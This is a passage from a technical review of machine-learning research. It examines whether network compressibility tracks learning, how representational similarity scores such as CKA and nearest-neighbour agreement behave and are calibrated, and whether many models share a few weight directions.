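The sizes don't match either. The estimated LLCs are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With an LLC of 500, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues call such estimates unrealistic for large networks and compare them only between snapshots of the same model, hoping that the errors stay about the same throughout training.

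Comparing snapshots creates a further problem, because the LLC and the critical number of levels both rise during training. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the critical number of levels against the training step instead of the LLC, the curves looked much the same. Almost anything that grows steadily during training would have correlated well with compressibility. A more convincing test would compare models that have trained for equally long but have different LLCs.

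Other compression methods gave weaker results. With low-rank approximation, models with a higher LLC were mostly less compressible, but for the 6.9-billion-weight model the trend levelled off late in training. When Urdshals and colleagues removed random attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens) and briefly retrained the model, the loss curves were too irregular to determine a critical value.

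### What the training schedule does

Rounding error also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tracked this error through the training of several public language models. For one of them, SmolLM3, the learning rate was constant for most of its roughly 11 trillion training tokens, and the damage from rounding to 4 bits stayed roughly constant too. The damage rose sharply only when the learning rate fell at the end.

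Earlier studies concluded that models become harder to quantize the more data they train on, which fits the idea that they have more to store. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that those studies mostly measured the effect of the learning rate. They trained a model with 160 million weights on various amounts of text, up to 100 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate at the end of each run. The rounding errors were about equal across the runs.

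Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also compared runs with different learning rates. At a similar loss, rounding harmed the runs with larger steps less, which suggests that the effect of a falling learning rate isn't only due to the model learning more as its loss drops. They attribute the difference to small steps leading training into narrower valleys, where the same rounding error raises the loss more. If so, two networks that have learned equally much can still differ in how far they compress.

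### Memorising first, simplifying later

Grokking provides a clearer test, because a network's training score stays perfect while the way it produces the answers changes. In 2024, DeMoss and colleagues found that the network's compressed size rose during memorisation and fell with generalisation, at every tolerance they tried.

Detecting the rise and fall in complexity required a good compressor. Rounding alone, without lowering the rank of the weight matrices, produced compressed sizes about twice as large. With that method, the rise and fall was no longer visible for the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay, and someone using only rounding might have concluded that these networks never became simpler. Even the best compressed sizes were too large for the standard theorems to guarantee anything about accuracy on new questions.

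Later work found a similar pattern in the LLC. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. They estimated the LLC from the training questions alone, yet on average it rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen questions climbed.

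They also derived formulas for the LLC, but the evidence for its decline comes from the measurements, and the formulas don't explain it. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give upper bounds of about 27,000 for a memorising solution and about 81,000 for a generalising one, whereas the measured LLC falls as the network moves from memorising to generalising. The two bounds aren't really comparable, because the one for memorisation treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights.

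Cullen and colleagues also tracked the curvature of the loss, or how steeply it rises around the trained weights. Curvature and LLC moved together until the network generalised. After that, the LLC kept falling while the curvature rose. Rounding seems to do more damage where the loss is steep, so a network could become simpler as measured by the LLC while becoming harder to round.

### A measure that runs the other way

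A different measure of complexity falls where the LLC rises. To compute it, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, treat the weights as a long string and look for patterns in it. They round each weight to 8 bits, then put the first bits of all the weights in one grid, the second bits in another, and so on. They cut each grid into blocks of 4 by 4 bits and look up each block's complexity in a table. Researchers had made this table by running huge numbers of very small programs and counting a block as simple if many programs printed it. The authors add up the complexities of the blocks and divide the total by the total for random weights.

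By this measure Pythia-1B gets simpler as it trains, whereas Urdshals and colleagues found that Pythia models get more complex. Both results can be right because an untrained network is complex by the first measure and simple by the second. Its weights are random, so as a string they are as complex as possible. But it predicts badly whatever its weights are, so rounding them very coarsely would hardly raise its loss. Training creates patterns in the weights, which lowers the string's complexity, and makes more of their detail matter to the loss, which raises the LLC.

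The measures give more consistent results for memorisation. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that complexity rose again when an image classifier began to overfit, and that in a grokking experiment it stayed high until the network had generalised. They also found that the last few bits of each weight were close to random in trained image classifiers, which is consistent with how well these networks performed when their weights were rounded to 4 to 6 bits. But whether networks become simpler as they learn depends on whether one counts all the detail in the weights or only the detail that affects the loss.

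### Two compressions at different times

Training can also compress in ways that have little to do with file size, and *Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes two of them. In parameter-space compression, networks with different parameters end up with similar representations. In state-space compression, a representation comes to predict its own future better than the network's individual neurons predict it.

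Rajpal and Goodman's networks had 500 fixed, randomly connected neurons, followed by a trained layer with 10 outputs. The task was to predict the next step of a chaotic system with three underlying variables. They built 100 versions that differed in settings such as how strongly the fixed neurons drove one another. To measure parameter-space compression, they asked how well one could identify a network's version from how much its representation revealed about the three variables. A score of 1 means that one couldn't identify the version at all.

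The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, with half of the increase coming by about epoch 8 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). State-space compression got worse at first, started to recover after about epoch 10, and was halfway up by about epoch 40.

Rajpal and Goodman then repeated the training with mismatched targets, either in shuffled order or from a different sequence. Parameter-space compression still rose, to about 0.85, but state-space compression didn't recover. So networks can become more alike early in training without learning anything about how the system behaves over time. The score also compares only one number per network, and two representations can contain as much information about the three variables but be organised differently.

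### Larger models and damage that doesn't show

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found that larger Pythia models tolerated compression worse on one skill, whereas one would expect them to tolerate it better if they had more unused capacity. The models had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads find the right name and raise its score relative to the wrong one. Gupta and colleagues damaged these heads and measured how much of the lost score the rest of the network made up for.

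When the heads' contribution to the score fell by half a point, the model with 410 million weights ended slightly above its original score, while the 12-billion-weight model ended 0.38 points below its own. One reason is that other heads in the small model normally lower the right name's score, and they lower it less when the signal for that name is weaker. The large model has much less of this suppression to reduce.

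Rounding the same heads to 4 bits gave a similar result. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. When Gupta and colleagues instead pruned half of the attention heads at random, the amount of repair didn't fall steadily with model size, but it did fall when they chose pruning patterns that hit the important heads especially hard.

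These results all come from a single task with sentences built from templates. Architecture also affects how well a network compresses. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), a standard transformer with 730 million weights lost considerable accuracy at 8 bits, while one of the same size without residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output) kept most of it. Both did badly with activations rounded to 6 bits or fewer.

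In one test by Gupta and colleagues on the 410-million-weight model, rounding ten heads removed 1.70 points of their contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54. This makes loss an ambiguous measure of compressibility in general, because a small rise may mean that rounding spared the important parts, or that it damaged them and other parts compensated.

### The same amount, different contents

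At best, compressibility measures how much information a network has stored, not what that information is. Suppose two networks each memorise a different list of random answers in place of the training answers in the grokking example. Each network has to store about 17,400 bits, so a perfect compressor would shrink them to about the same size. Yet the lists are unrelated, so studying one network would not help anyone predict the other's answers.

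Networks can also learn the same thing but differ in complexity. Cullen and colleagues trained networks of various widths on the same addition task. All of them eventually generalised, but their final LLCs grew in proportion to their width. The wide networks seem to have spread the rule over all their neurons, because the LLC would have stayed the same if they had learned the narrow network's solution and left their other neurons idle. A higher LLC here therefore reflects a different way of storing the rule rather than additional knowledge of arithmetic.

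## When two networks count as representing the same thing

Two networks that compress to the same size may have learned different things, so researchers looking for shared structure compare activations. They feed the same inputs to both networks and record the activations of one layer in each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Whether the tables match depends on which differences researchers choose to ignore, and much of the dispute about convergence is about that choice.

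### From identical activations to shared neighbours

The strictest standard is identical activations, where each neuron in one network has the same activation as its counterpart in the other on every input. Separately trained networks almost never meet it. Even swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes the activations at those positions without changing the network's outputs.

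A looser standard lets one cloud of points be a rotated copy of the other, and usually also allows mirror images and changes of overall scale. All angles and relative distances between inputs are then the same in both networks. An even looser standard allows any reversible linear map, which can also stretch the cloud in some directions and squash it in others. Linear classifiers can then read the same information from both networks, though each network may need a different classifier. Finally, one can require only that each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

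Suppose a network places four inputs at the corners of a rectangle: a dog at (2, 1), a wolf at (2, −1), a car at (−2, 1) and a truck at (−2, −1). The table compares this network with three altered copies. The first score, from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), is 1 whenever a reversible linear map turns one representation into the other.

| Change to the copy | CCA | Linear CKA | Shared nearest neighbour |
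|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretch the horizontal axis threefold | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Stretch the vertical axis threefold | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |

The vertical stretch puts the dog closer to the car than to the wolf, and every input gets a new nearest neighbour. Two networks can therefore be equal up to a linear map even when no input has the same nearest neighbour in both.

### What the two common scores measure

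To compute linear CKA, one subtracts each column's average from the tables and then takes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a table's entries. Each entry of XᵀY adds up, over all inputs, the product of one neuron's activation in the first network and one neuron's activation in the second. The score is 1 if the inner products between inputs are the same in both networks, apart from a common factor. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't change it, but uneven stretching does.

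High-variance directions dominate the score, so stretching the rectangle's long side hardly lowered it. Those directions may not be the important ones, as Li and colleagues found when they deleted them from OLMo-2 7B.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where n is the number of inputs and N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first network. Researchers often set k to 10. If an input's ten neighbours in one network include three of its ten neighbours in the other, that input contributes 0.3 to the average.

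The score depends only on which points are neighbours. If a network keeps dogs in one tight group and trucks in another, moving the whole truck group to the far side of the cloud barely changes the score. The score is also the same whether the tenth neighbour is almost as close as the first or a hundred times as far away.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. As part of their evidence, Huh and colleagues gave photographs to vision models and the captions to language models. They then checked whether photographs that a vision model represented similarly had captions that a language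 model also represented similarly. Agreement increased as the models got larger.

They suggested three causes:

- **Many tasks.** Each task that a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that performs many tasks.
- **Greater capacity.** A larger network can get closer to the best representation for its training objective. If different objectives have nearly the same best representation, larger networks should also get closer to one another.
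- **A bias to simple solutions.** Among the representations that fit the data, networks favour simple ones, and larger networks do so more strongly.

Only the simplicity bias argument is about compression, and it has the same problems as the general compression argument. What counts as simple depends on the network, and there is little evidence that training approaches the shortest description. The pressure from many tasks would exist even if networks had no preference for short descriptions. The capacity argument is in tension with the popular version of the compression argument, in which networks find structure because they lack the room to memorise. So convergence, if it happens, isn't by itself evidence that compression caused it.

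*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that there is no consensus on what the networks are supposed to converge to. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform". This claim is much weaker if the transform can be any linear map than if it can only be a rotation.

Huh and colleagues did give a more exact version, which *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes before rejecting it. In this version the inner product of two events' representations equals their pointwise mutual information,

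PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) )

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two events occur together with how often they would by chance. If dogs and leashes each appear in 1% of scenes, and both appear in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is log 50. A vision model and a language model that had both learned these PMI values would have the same inner products between events, so their representations would be equal up to rotation, which is a demanding prediction about their whole geometry. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* objects that representations could not converge to the underlying probabilities, because those probabilities are not themselves a representation.

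*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. An internal state that responds to dogs and sometimes to wolves could represent "dog", with occasional mistakes, or "dog or wolf". Scores based on how activations vary together cannot distinguish these readings, because the activations are the same under both. A perfect match between two networks could therefore leave open what either one represents.

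### What unrelated networks score

A similarity score means little unless we know what score two unrelated networks would get. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that for many common scores, this baseline depends on the size of the networks.

Take two networks with d neurons each, whose activations on n inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the d² entries of XᵀY is a sum of n random products. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, but not entirely: the square of such a sum averages n, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about nd². In XᵀX, the d entries on the diagonal are sums of squares, which can't cancel. Each is about n, so their squares add up to about dn², and the remaining entries contribute about another nd². The same holds for YᵀY. This gives

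CKA ≈ nd² / (dn² + nd²) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks of width 1,024 have a CKA score of about 0.5, and two of width 4,096 have a score of about 0.8. Real activations are spread less evenly than these figures assume, which usually lowers the score for unrelated networks, but Gröger and colleagues found that width inflated the scores of real networks too. Larger models tend to be wider, so if a researcher tests every model on the same inputs, CKA can rise with model size even if the models' representations aren't converging.

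The neighbour score is far less vulnerable to the effect of network width. If two networks are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a k/(n − 1) chance of being a neighbour in the other. For k = 10 and n = 1,001, the chance is 0.01, however wide the networks are.

Depth also inflates scores. Researchers seldom know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. With more pairs, the highest score tends to rise by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues prove that its expected excess over the average is at most proportional to √(log M) for M pairs, so the growth is slow. But in their simulations with random activations, the highest CKA was still clearly larger for 128-layer networks than for two-layer networks.

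Their correction, null calibration, measures the luck directly:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the activations for a photograph of a dog now sit beside those for a caption about a bridge. Use the same shuffle for every layer of that network.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
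5. Replace the original score s with (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below τ.

Shuffling preserves the width, the number of layers and the shape of each cloud of points, and destroys only the correspondence between inputs. Suppose two small networks score 0.55 against a threshold of 0.50, while two large ones score 0.82 against 0.80. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.10, so the apparent convergence disappears.

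Gröger and colleagues applied this to 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one cloud fits the other after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. Some correlation remained for all three measures, but most of the evidence that whole geometries converge had come from the networks' width and depth.

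Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds mainly to distances between nearby inputs, and found no agreement after calibration. The models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same geometry would share neighbours. The mismatch in distances is a serious problem for the exact version of the Platonic hypothesis, because matching inner products require matching distances.

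Agreement can also be well above chance but still low. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, two networks that share only one neighbour in ten agree at about ten times the chance level.

### Relations and distances

The scores that survived calibration differ from those that didn't in two ways. The neighbour score is local and ignores the size of distances, while linear CKA uses the whole cloud of points and depends on numerical values. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger and colleagues attributed to locality a result that comes from ignoring the size of distances.

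To separate the two, they needed a score that covers the whole cloud but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all n inputs. Each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction that two networks' trees share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance, and agreement generally rose with model size, as it did for neighbours.

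You and colleagues then required distances to agree too. They rescaled the distances in each network and gave every shared link a weight of

exp( −|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ )

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two networks, and τ (no relation to the threshold above) sets the tolerance. If one length is 20% greater than the other, the link keeps 83% of its weight at τ = 1, 16% at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01. At those three settings, the neighbour score kept on average 86%, 39% and 6% of its calibrated value. The tree score kept 83%, 35% and 5.5%.

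Any such penalty must lower the scores, and τ = 0.01 requires agreement to within about 1%, which few would expect. The more informative result is that the rise in agreement with model size also flattened as the tolerance shrank, for both neighbours and trees. The same happened when You and colleagues used distances that follow the local shape of the cloud, and when they compared video models with language models.

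Their case against locality is weaker because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This probably explains part of the high rank correlation, 0.968, between the tree score and the neighbour score. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. Their results are good evidence that networks agree on relations more than on distances, but they don't show how far the agreement extends beyond close neighbours.

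### Shared features that the scores miss

Similarity scores can also be too low. When features overlap in superposition, two networks may have exactly the same features but arrange them differently, so their activations look dissimilar.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the effect on linear CKA. In their model, a network's activations are y = Az, where z lists the strengths of the features and A is a table that says how much each feature contributes to each neuron. With many inputs and uncorrelated features, CKA depends only on the two networks' tables A. If both networks have the same F features, and each assigns them to its d neurons at random, the score is about

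d / (d + F)

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, the score is 0.09, although the networks represent exactly the same features. Under the same assumptions, two networks with 300 neurons each that share only half of their 1,000 features score about 0.12, so the pair with less in common scores higher. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

Null calibration removes agreement that arises by chance but can't restore agreement that overlapping features hide, so the collapse of calibrated CKA doesn't show that the networks have different features. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may look more alike partly because they pack their features less tightly. They also suggest that packing distorts overall distances more than neighbourhoods. That would fit what Gröger and colleagues found, but Liu and colleagues leave the mathematics of the neighbour score to future work.

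Scores that match individual neurons can also miss features that two networks share. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give the example of a neuron that mixes three features equally. Its correlation with a neuron that responds to only one of them is 1/√3, or 0.58. They trained pairs of small networks on 64 artificial features, starting each network from different random weights. In networks with 32 neurons, both members of a pair represented nearly all the features, yet almost no neuron in one had a close match in the other. Separating the features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raised the match between the networks towards 1.

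Longon and colleagues repeated this with pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starts. Matching SAE features instead of neurons raised agreement in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a late layer of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, and they concede that the SAEs may have created new representations instead of uncovering existing ones.

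Liu and colleagues compared different image networks, DINO and CLIP. For most pairs and layers, one network's SAE features predicted the other's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. However, they trained each pair of SAEs jointly, with a penalty whenever features from one network failed to reconstruct the other's activations. This penalty pushes the SAEs toward a common code, so some of the improvement may come from the method. The theory also assumes that the networks pack their features in unrelated ways. If similar training leads to similar packing, superposition hides less of the similarity between the networks.

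### Data, architecture or learning

Even a well-calibrated score doesn't show why two networks agree. Two photographs of snow have similar pixels, and a network with random weights will often keep similar inputs close together. Two networks could therefore agree on which images are neighbours, and pass the shuffling test, without any training. Comparing a network given photographs with one given captions reduces this problem because the inputs have no pixels in common, but comparisons between vision models need further controls.

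In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) showed 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object to 162 vision models and measured how similarly each model represented every pair of photographs. They then summarised each model's similarities with 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. For example, one dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red things. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its counterparts in the other models, after a correction based on shuffling.

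The median score was 0.22 and the highest was 0.54. Refitting the dimensions of a single model from different random starts gave a typical agreement of 0.84, which serves as a rough ceiling. Random noise scored 0.030, and image pixels and untrained networks also scored near the bottom of the scale. So neither the photographs nor an architecture with random weights accounts for most of the agreement, and training must contribute. Because Mahner and colleagues compared these baselines with the trained models, the low scores show that untrained networks lack what trained ones share, but not whether untrained networks resemble each other.

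Among 64 models trained to classify the same collection of photographs, ImageNet, universality didn't differ reliably between convolutional networks, transformers and two other types of architecture. But the uncertainty is wide enough that architecture could still account for more than a quarter of the variation between models.

The training task made more difference. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, the type of task explained about 60% of the variation. Recognising objects and scenes gave more universal dimensions than tasks such as removing noise from an image. Training on a larger version of ImageNet had no detectable effect, and seven CLIP models trained on different collections of web images had similar scores. But in a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

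Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains universality. That is fair for architecture and the amount of data, but their results suggest that image content and the kind of task matter. If so, some of the agreement between vision models comes from training them on similar images for similar tasks.

Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted its universality. This fits poorly with the idea that networks converge because they become more capable. However, the measure differs from the neighbour score, and the comparison covers only vision models.

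The study also had people look at the photographs with the highest weights on each dimension. They could find nothing in common among the photographs for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the highly universal dimensions grouped photographs by the kind of object they showed. But the dimensions peculiar to one model accounted for as much of that model's similarities between photographs as the universal ones did, so describing only the shared dimensions would leave out much of what each network represents.

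Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting neural activity in the visual cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74). Macaques don't learn ImageNet's labels, so shared labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The choice of images may be part of it, because both the test photographs and most of the training sets show things that people chose to photograph. Mahner and colleagues note that they haven't tested images that matter little to humans.

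## Whether many models share a few directions in their weights

Similarity scores compare activations, so they depend on the inputs as well as the networks. The most literal claim of shared structure is about the weights themselves. If many networks had learned the same structure, one could stack their weights, compress them together and store the common part once.

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, looked for shared directions in the weights of more than 1,200 models. They concluded that networks with the same architecture converge on a few common directions in each layer, largely regardless of their starting weights or training data. They make a good case that joint compression can store many related models in little space, but their evidence for convergence is much weaker because most of the models seem to be modified copies of a few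 pretrained networks.

### How joint compression works

A layer's weight matrix has one row for each output neuron and one column for each input. Each row is therefore a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has inputs. In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps for each layer:

1. Pool the rows from all the models, compute the average row and subtract it from every row.
2. Find the direction in which the pooled rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variance, and so on.
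3. Keep the first k directions and discard the rest. One can fix k in advance, often at 16, or keep as many directions as it takes to cover a set share of the variance.
4. Replace each row with the closest one that the average row and the k directions can produce.

The rebuilt matrix of model m is then

Ŵₘ = μ + CₘUᵀ

where μ is the average row (added to every row), U holds the shared directions, and Cₘ holds the model's own coefficients. Models that share μ and U can still differ a great deal. For a matrix of 768 by 768 and 16 directions, each model has 768 × 16 = 12,288 coefficients of its own, in place of 589,824 weights. In some runs Kaushik and colleagues compressed the columns in the same way as the rows, which leaves each model far fewer.

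If the models were all fine-tuned from one base model, the shared part can also contain the base's weights. Suppose the base has a layer with two rows, (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0), and fine-tuning changes the second and third entries of each row by 0.1 or −0.1 at random in each of many copies, so the changes have nothing in common. The average row is close to zero, so subtracting it removes almost nothing of the base. The pooled rows have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 0.01 along each of the others, so one shared direction accounts for 99.8% of the total. Keeping only that direction turns every copy back into the base, with the direction stored in U and the same coefficients, 3 and −3, in every Cₘ.

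Averaging each weight separately over the models would instead put the base into μ. The directions would then describe only the changes, and in this example no direction would cover much more than half of them. Kaushik and colleagues' theory uses this weight-by-weight average, but their procedure uses the average row, and they acknowledge the difference.

### Collections built on one base model

The largest collection consists of 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different language task. A LoRA adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to the base model's matrix W, which stays fixed during training. The thin matrices had rank 16, so the 500 A matrices for each layer have 500 × 16 = 8,000 rows in total. If the adapters were unrelated, these rows could span all 4,096 dimensions of the layer's input, but Kaushik and colleagues found that 16 or fewer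 directions held most of the information.

They also rebuilt adapters for nine tasks that they hadn't used to find the directions. They scored the outputs with Rouge-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer. The original adapters scored 73.7. The rebuilt adapters scored 55.8 when the directions came from 50 other adapters, and 72.3 when they came from 450. Directions from other tasks could therefore nearly match the original adapters on new tasks, though it took a few hundred tasks to find them.

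This is the best evidence from models with a common base, because the adapters don't include the base's weights. But the base still influences the adapters. Each step of plain gradient descent changes the rows of A by combinations of the layer's input activations. All 500 adapters receive those activations from the same base model, and a language model's activations often vary mostly along a few directions. Unrelated tasks could therefore push A in similar directions.

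A usually starts from random numbers, and if all the adapters started from the same ones, that alone would produce about 16 common directions in A. Another problem, raised by Kaushik and colleagues, is that different pairs of A and B can have the same product. They suggest analysing the product instead, since it is what changes the model's behaviour.

In a control test, adapters rebuilt from directions other than the main ones performed drastically worse. This confirms that the main directions matter to the adapters, but performance would have dropped regardless of what had made the adapters alike.

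The collection of 50 language models fine-tuned from LLaMA3-8B is weaker evidence, because the pooled matrices contain the base model's weights. Kaushik and colleagues show that a few directions cover most of the variance in every layer, but the same was true in the example with random changes. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by 5% of its overall size, in ways unrelated to the base, the changes make up about 0.05² = 0.25% of the sum of squares. Directions that cover 99% of the variance could therefore miss the changes entirely.

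### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

The objection about a common base depends on fine-tuned models staying close to where they started. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) provide some evidence that they do. They tried to identify the ancestry of language models from weights alone, using more than 110 pairs. Existing similarity measures gave high scores to pairs with a common base. One of these measures, CKA applied to attention weights, gave low scores to independently trained pairs. It also gave low scores, many below 0.01, to models of different sizes from the same series.

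By this measure, models built on a common base had similar weights, but models that only had similar architectures and training methods did not. The comparison is imperfect because matrices of different sizes are harder to match. Fine-tuning also has a detectable effect, since Chen and colleagues could use the directions in the weights to tell apart models with the same base but different later training.

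In *CERSA*, Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026) built a fine-tuning method on the hypothesis that fine-tuning may mix a matrix's main directions with one another but doesn't change the space they span. The method splits each pretrained matrix into directions and keeps the main ones, often 10–50% of the dimensions, which cover 90–95% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. It then trains only a small matrix that recombines them. On a large vision transformer, lowering the threshold to 90% reduced accuracy by only about 0.3% on average over three image datasets.

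Fine-tuning can evidently work well when restricted to the base model's main directions. Models fine-tuned this way would share those directions, however different their tasks. But this doesn't prove that ordinary fine-tuning also stays within them. To test that directly, one could measure the angles between each fine-tuned model's main directions and the base model's, then compare them with the angles between the main directions of independently trained models.

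### Five hundred vision transformers

Kaushik and colleagues also downloaded about 500 vision transformers from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, without filtering them. They rebuilt a few of the models from 16 shared directions per layer and tested them:

| Rebuilt models | Original accuracy | Rebuilt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In the pool used to find the directions | 94.4% | 94.1% |
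| Left out of the pool | 91.3% | 87.8% |

For the models left out, the error rate rose from 8.7% to 12.2%, an increase of two fifths. That is a modest loss for so much compression, but what we can conclude about convergence depends on where the models came from.

The main text describes the models as having varied initialisations, but the appendix lists them as fine-tuned models under the name vit-base-patch16-224, a widely used pretrained model. Many have names such as "vit-base-patch16-224-finetuned-flowers". Kaushik and colleagues don't count how many share this base, but the names suggest that most do, probably including the models they left out. The models also don't cover 500 separate tasks, since some names differ only in a training setting, such as the learning-rate schedule.

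The compression also excludes the first and last layers, whose shapes vary between tasks. The last layer turns the network's features into labels, so it holds much of what is specific to a task. A useful baseline would combine the middle layers of the unmodified base model with each fine-tuned model's own first and last layers. If that did nearly as well as the compressed models, the shared directions would mostly describe the base model.

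The small number of directions is also puzzling. These transformers have 768 dimensions, so 16 directions are only about 2% of the total. No shared set of 16 directions can fit a model's weights better than the best 16 for that model alone, and Ge and colleagues needed at least five times that proportion for a single larger transformer. Perhaps a model can lose much of the variance in its weights and stay accurate, or the smaller models' weights are concentrated in fewer directions.

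### Networks trained from scratch

The best reply to the objection is to use models without a common base. Kaushik and colleagues collected nine ResNet-50 image networks, each trained from its own random start, on data ranging from everyday objects and scenes to faces, medical scans and house numbers. For each of five target networks, they found the directions shared by the other eight and used them to rebuild the target. The original networks had an average accuracy of 81.00%. The rebuilt networks averaged 56.69% when the directions covered 60% of the variance, 77.91% at 80%, and 80.85% at 95%.

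Inheritance can't explain this result, but the shared directions describe only small pieces of each layer. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image, with one kernel for each pair of input and output channels. Kaushik and colleagues pooled these kernels instead of whole rows of the weight matrix. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine numbers, so its directions lie in a space of only nine dimensions. A 1 × 1 kernel is a single number, so all such kernels lie along one direction. In the standard ResNet-50 design, 36 of the 52 layers they compressed have 1 × 1 kernels, so the procedure reproduces those layers exactly.

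The test therefore concerns the spatial patterns in the other 16 layers, which have about 1.26 million kernels per network. At the 80% setting, each network keeps 2.1 million coefficients of its own, which is fewer than two per kernel instead of nine. At the 60% setting, it keeps barely more than one per kernel, so most of these kernels are each a single common pattern, scaled up, scaled down or reversed.

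That is a real regularity in independently trained networks, and it probably arises because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. But each network's own coefficients and untouched 1 × 1 layers still determine how strongly one channel affects another, so two networks could use the same few spatial patterns to compute quite different things.

Kaushik and colleagues consider the nine networks too few to be a good basis for finding shared directions, and treat the result as something like a lower bound. More networks might well improve the estimate, but the analysis still wouldn't test for directions across channels unless the researchers also changed what they pool.

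An experiment on 20 small networks, each trained from scratch to generate one 3D shape, comes closer to such a test because it compressed ordinary weight matrices. Compression raised the average distance between generated and true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087, with wide variation between shapes. The shared directions covered 95% of the variance, but Kaushik and colleagues don't report how many directions that took. If it took most of the available directions, the networks don't share a small subspace.

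### What the theory assumes

Kaushik and colleagues prove that, as the number of tasks T grows, the k strongest directions estimated from learned models approach the true ones. One part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the other depends on how well each model learned its task. Both parts are larger when the k-th direction is only slightly stronger than the next. They state that the theorem doesn't show that a small shared subspace exists. It would hold even if the tasks needed thousands of directions, since some k of them would still be the strongest.

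The theorem is also about the functions that models compute. To apply it to weights, Kaushik and colleagues assume that all models start from the same weights and that their outputs change linearly as the weights change. This idealised setting resembles fine-tuning, but it excludes models that start from different weights, which are the most important case for convergence.

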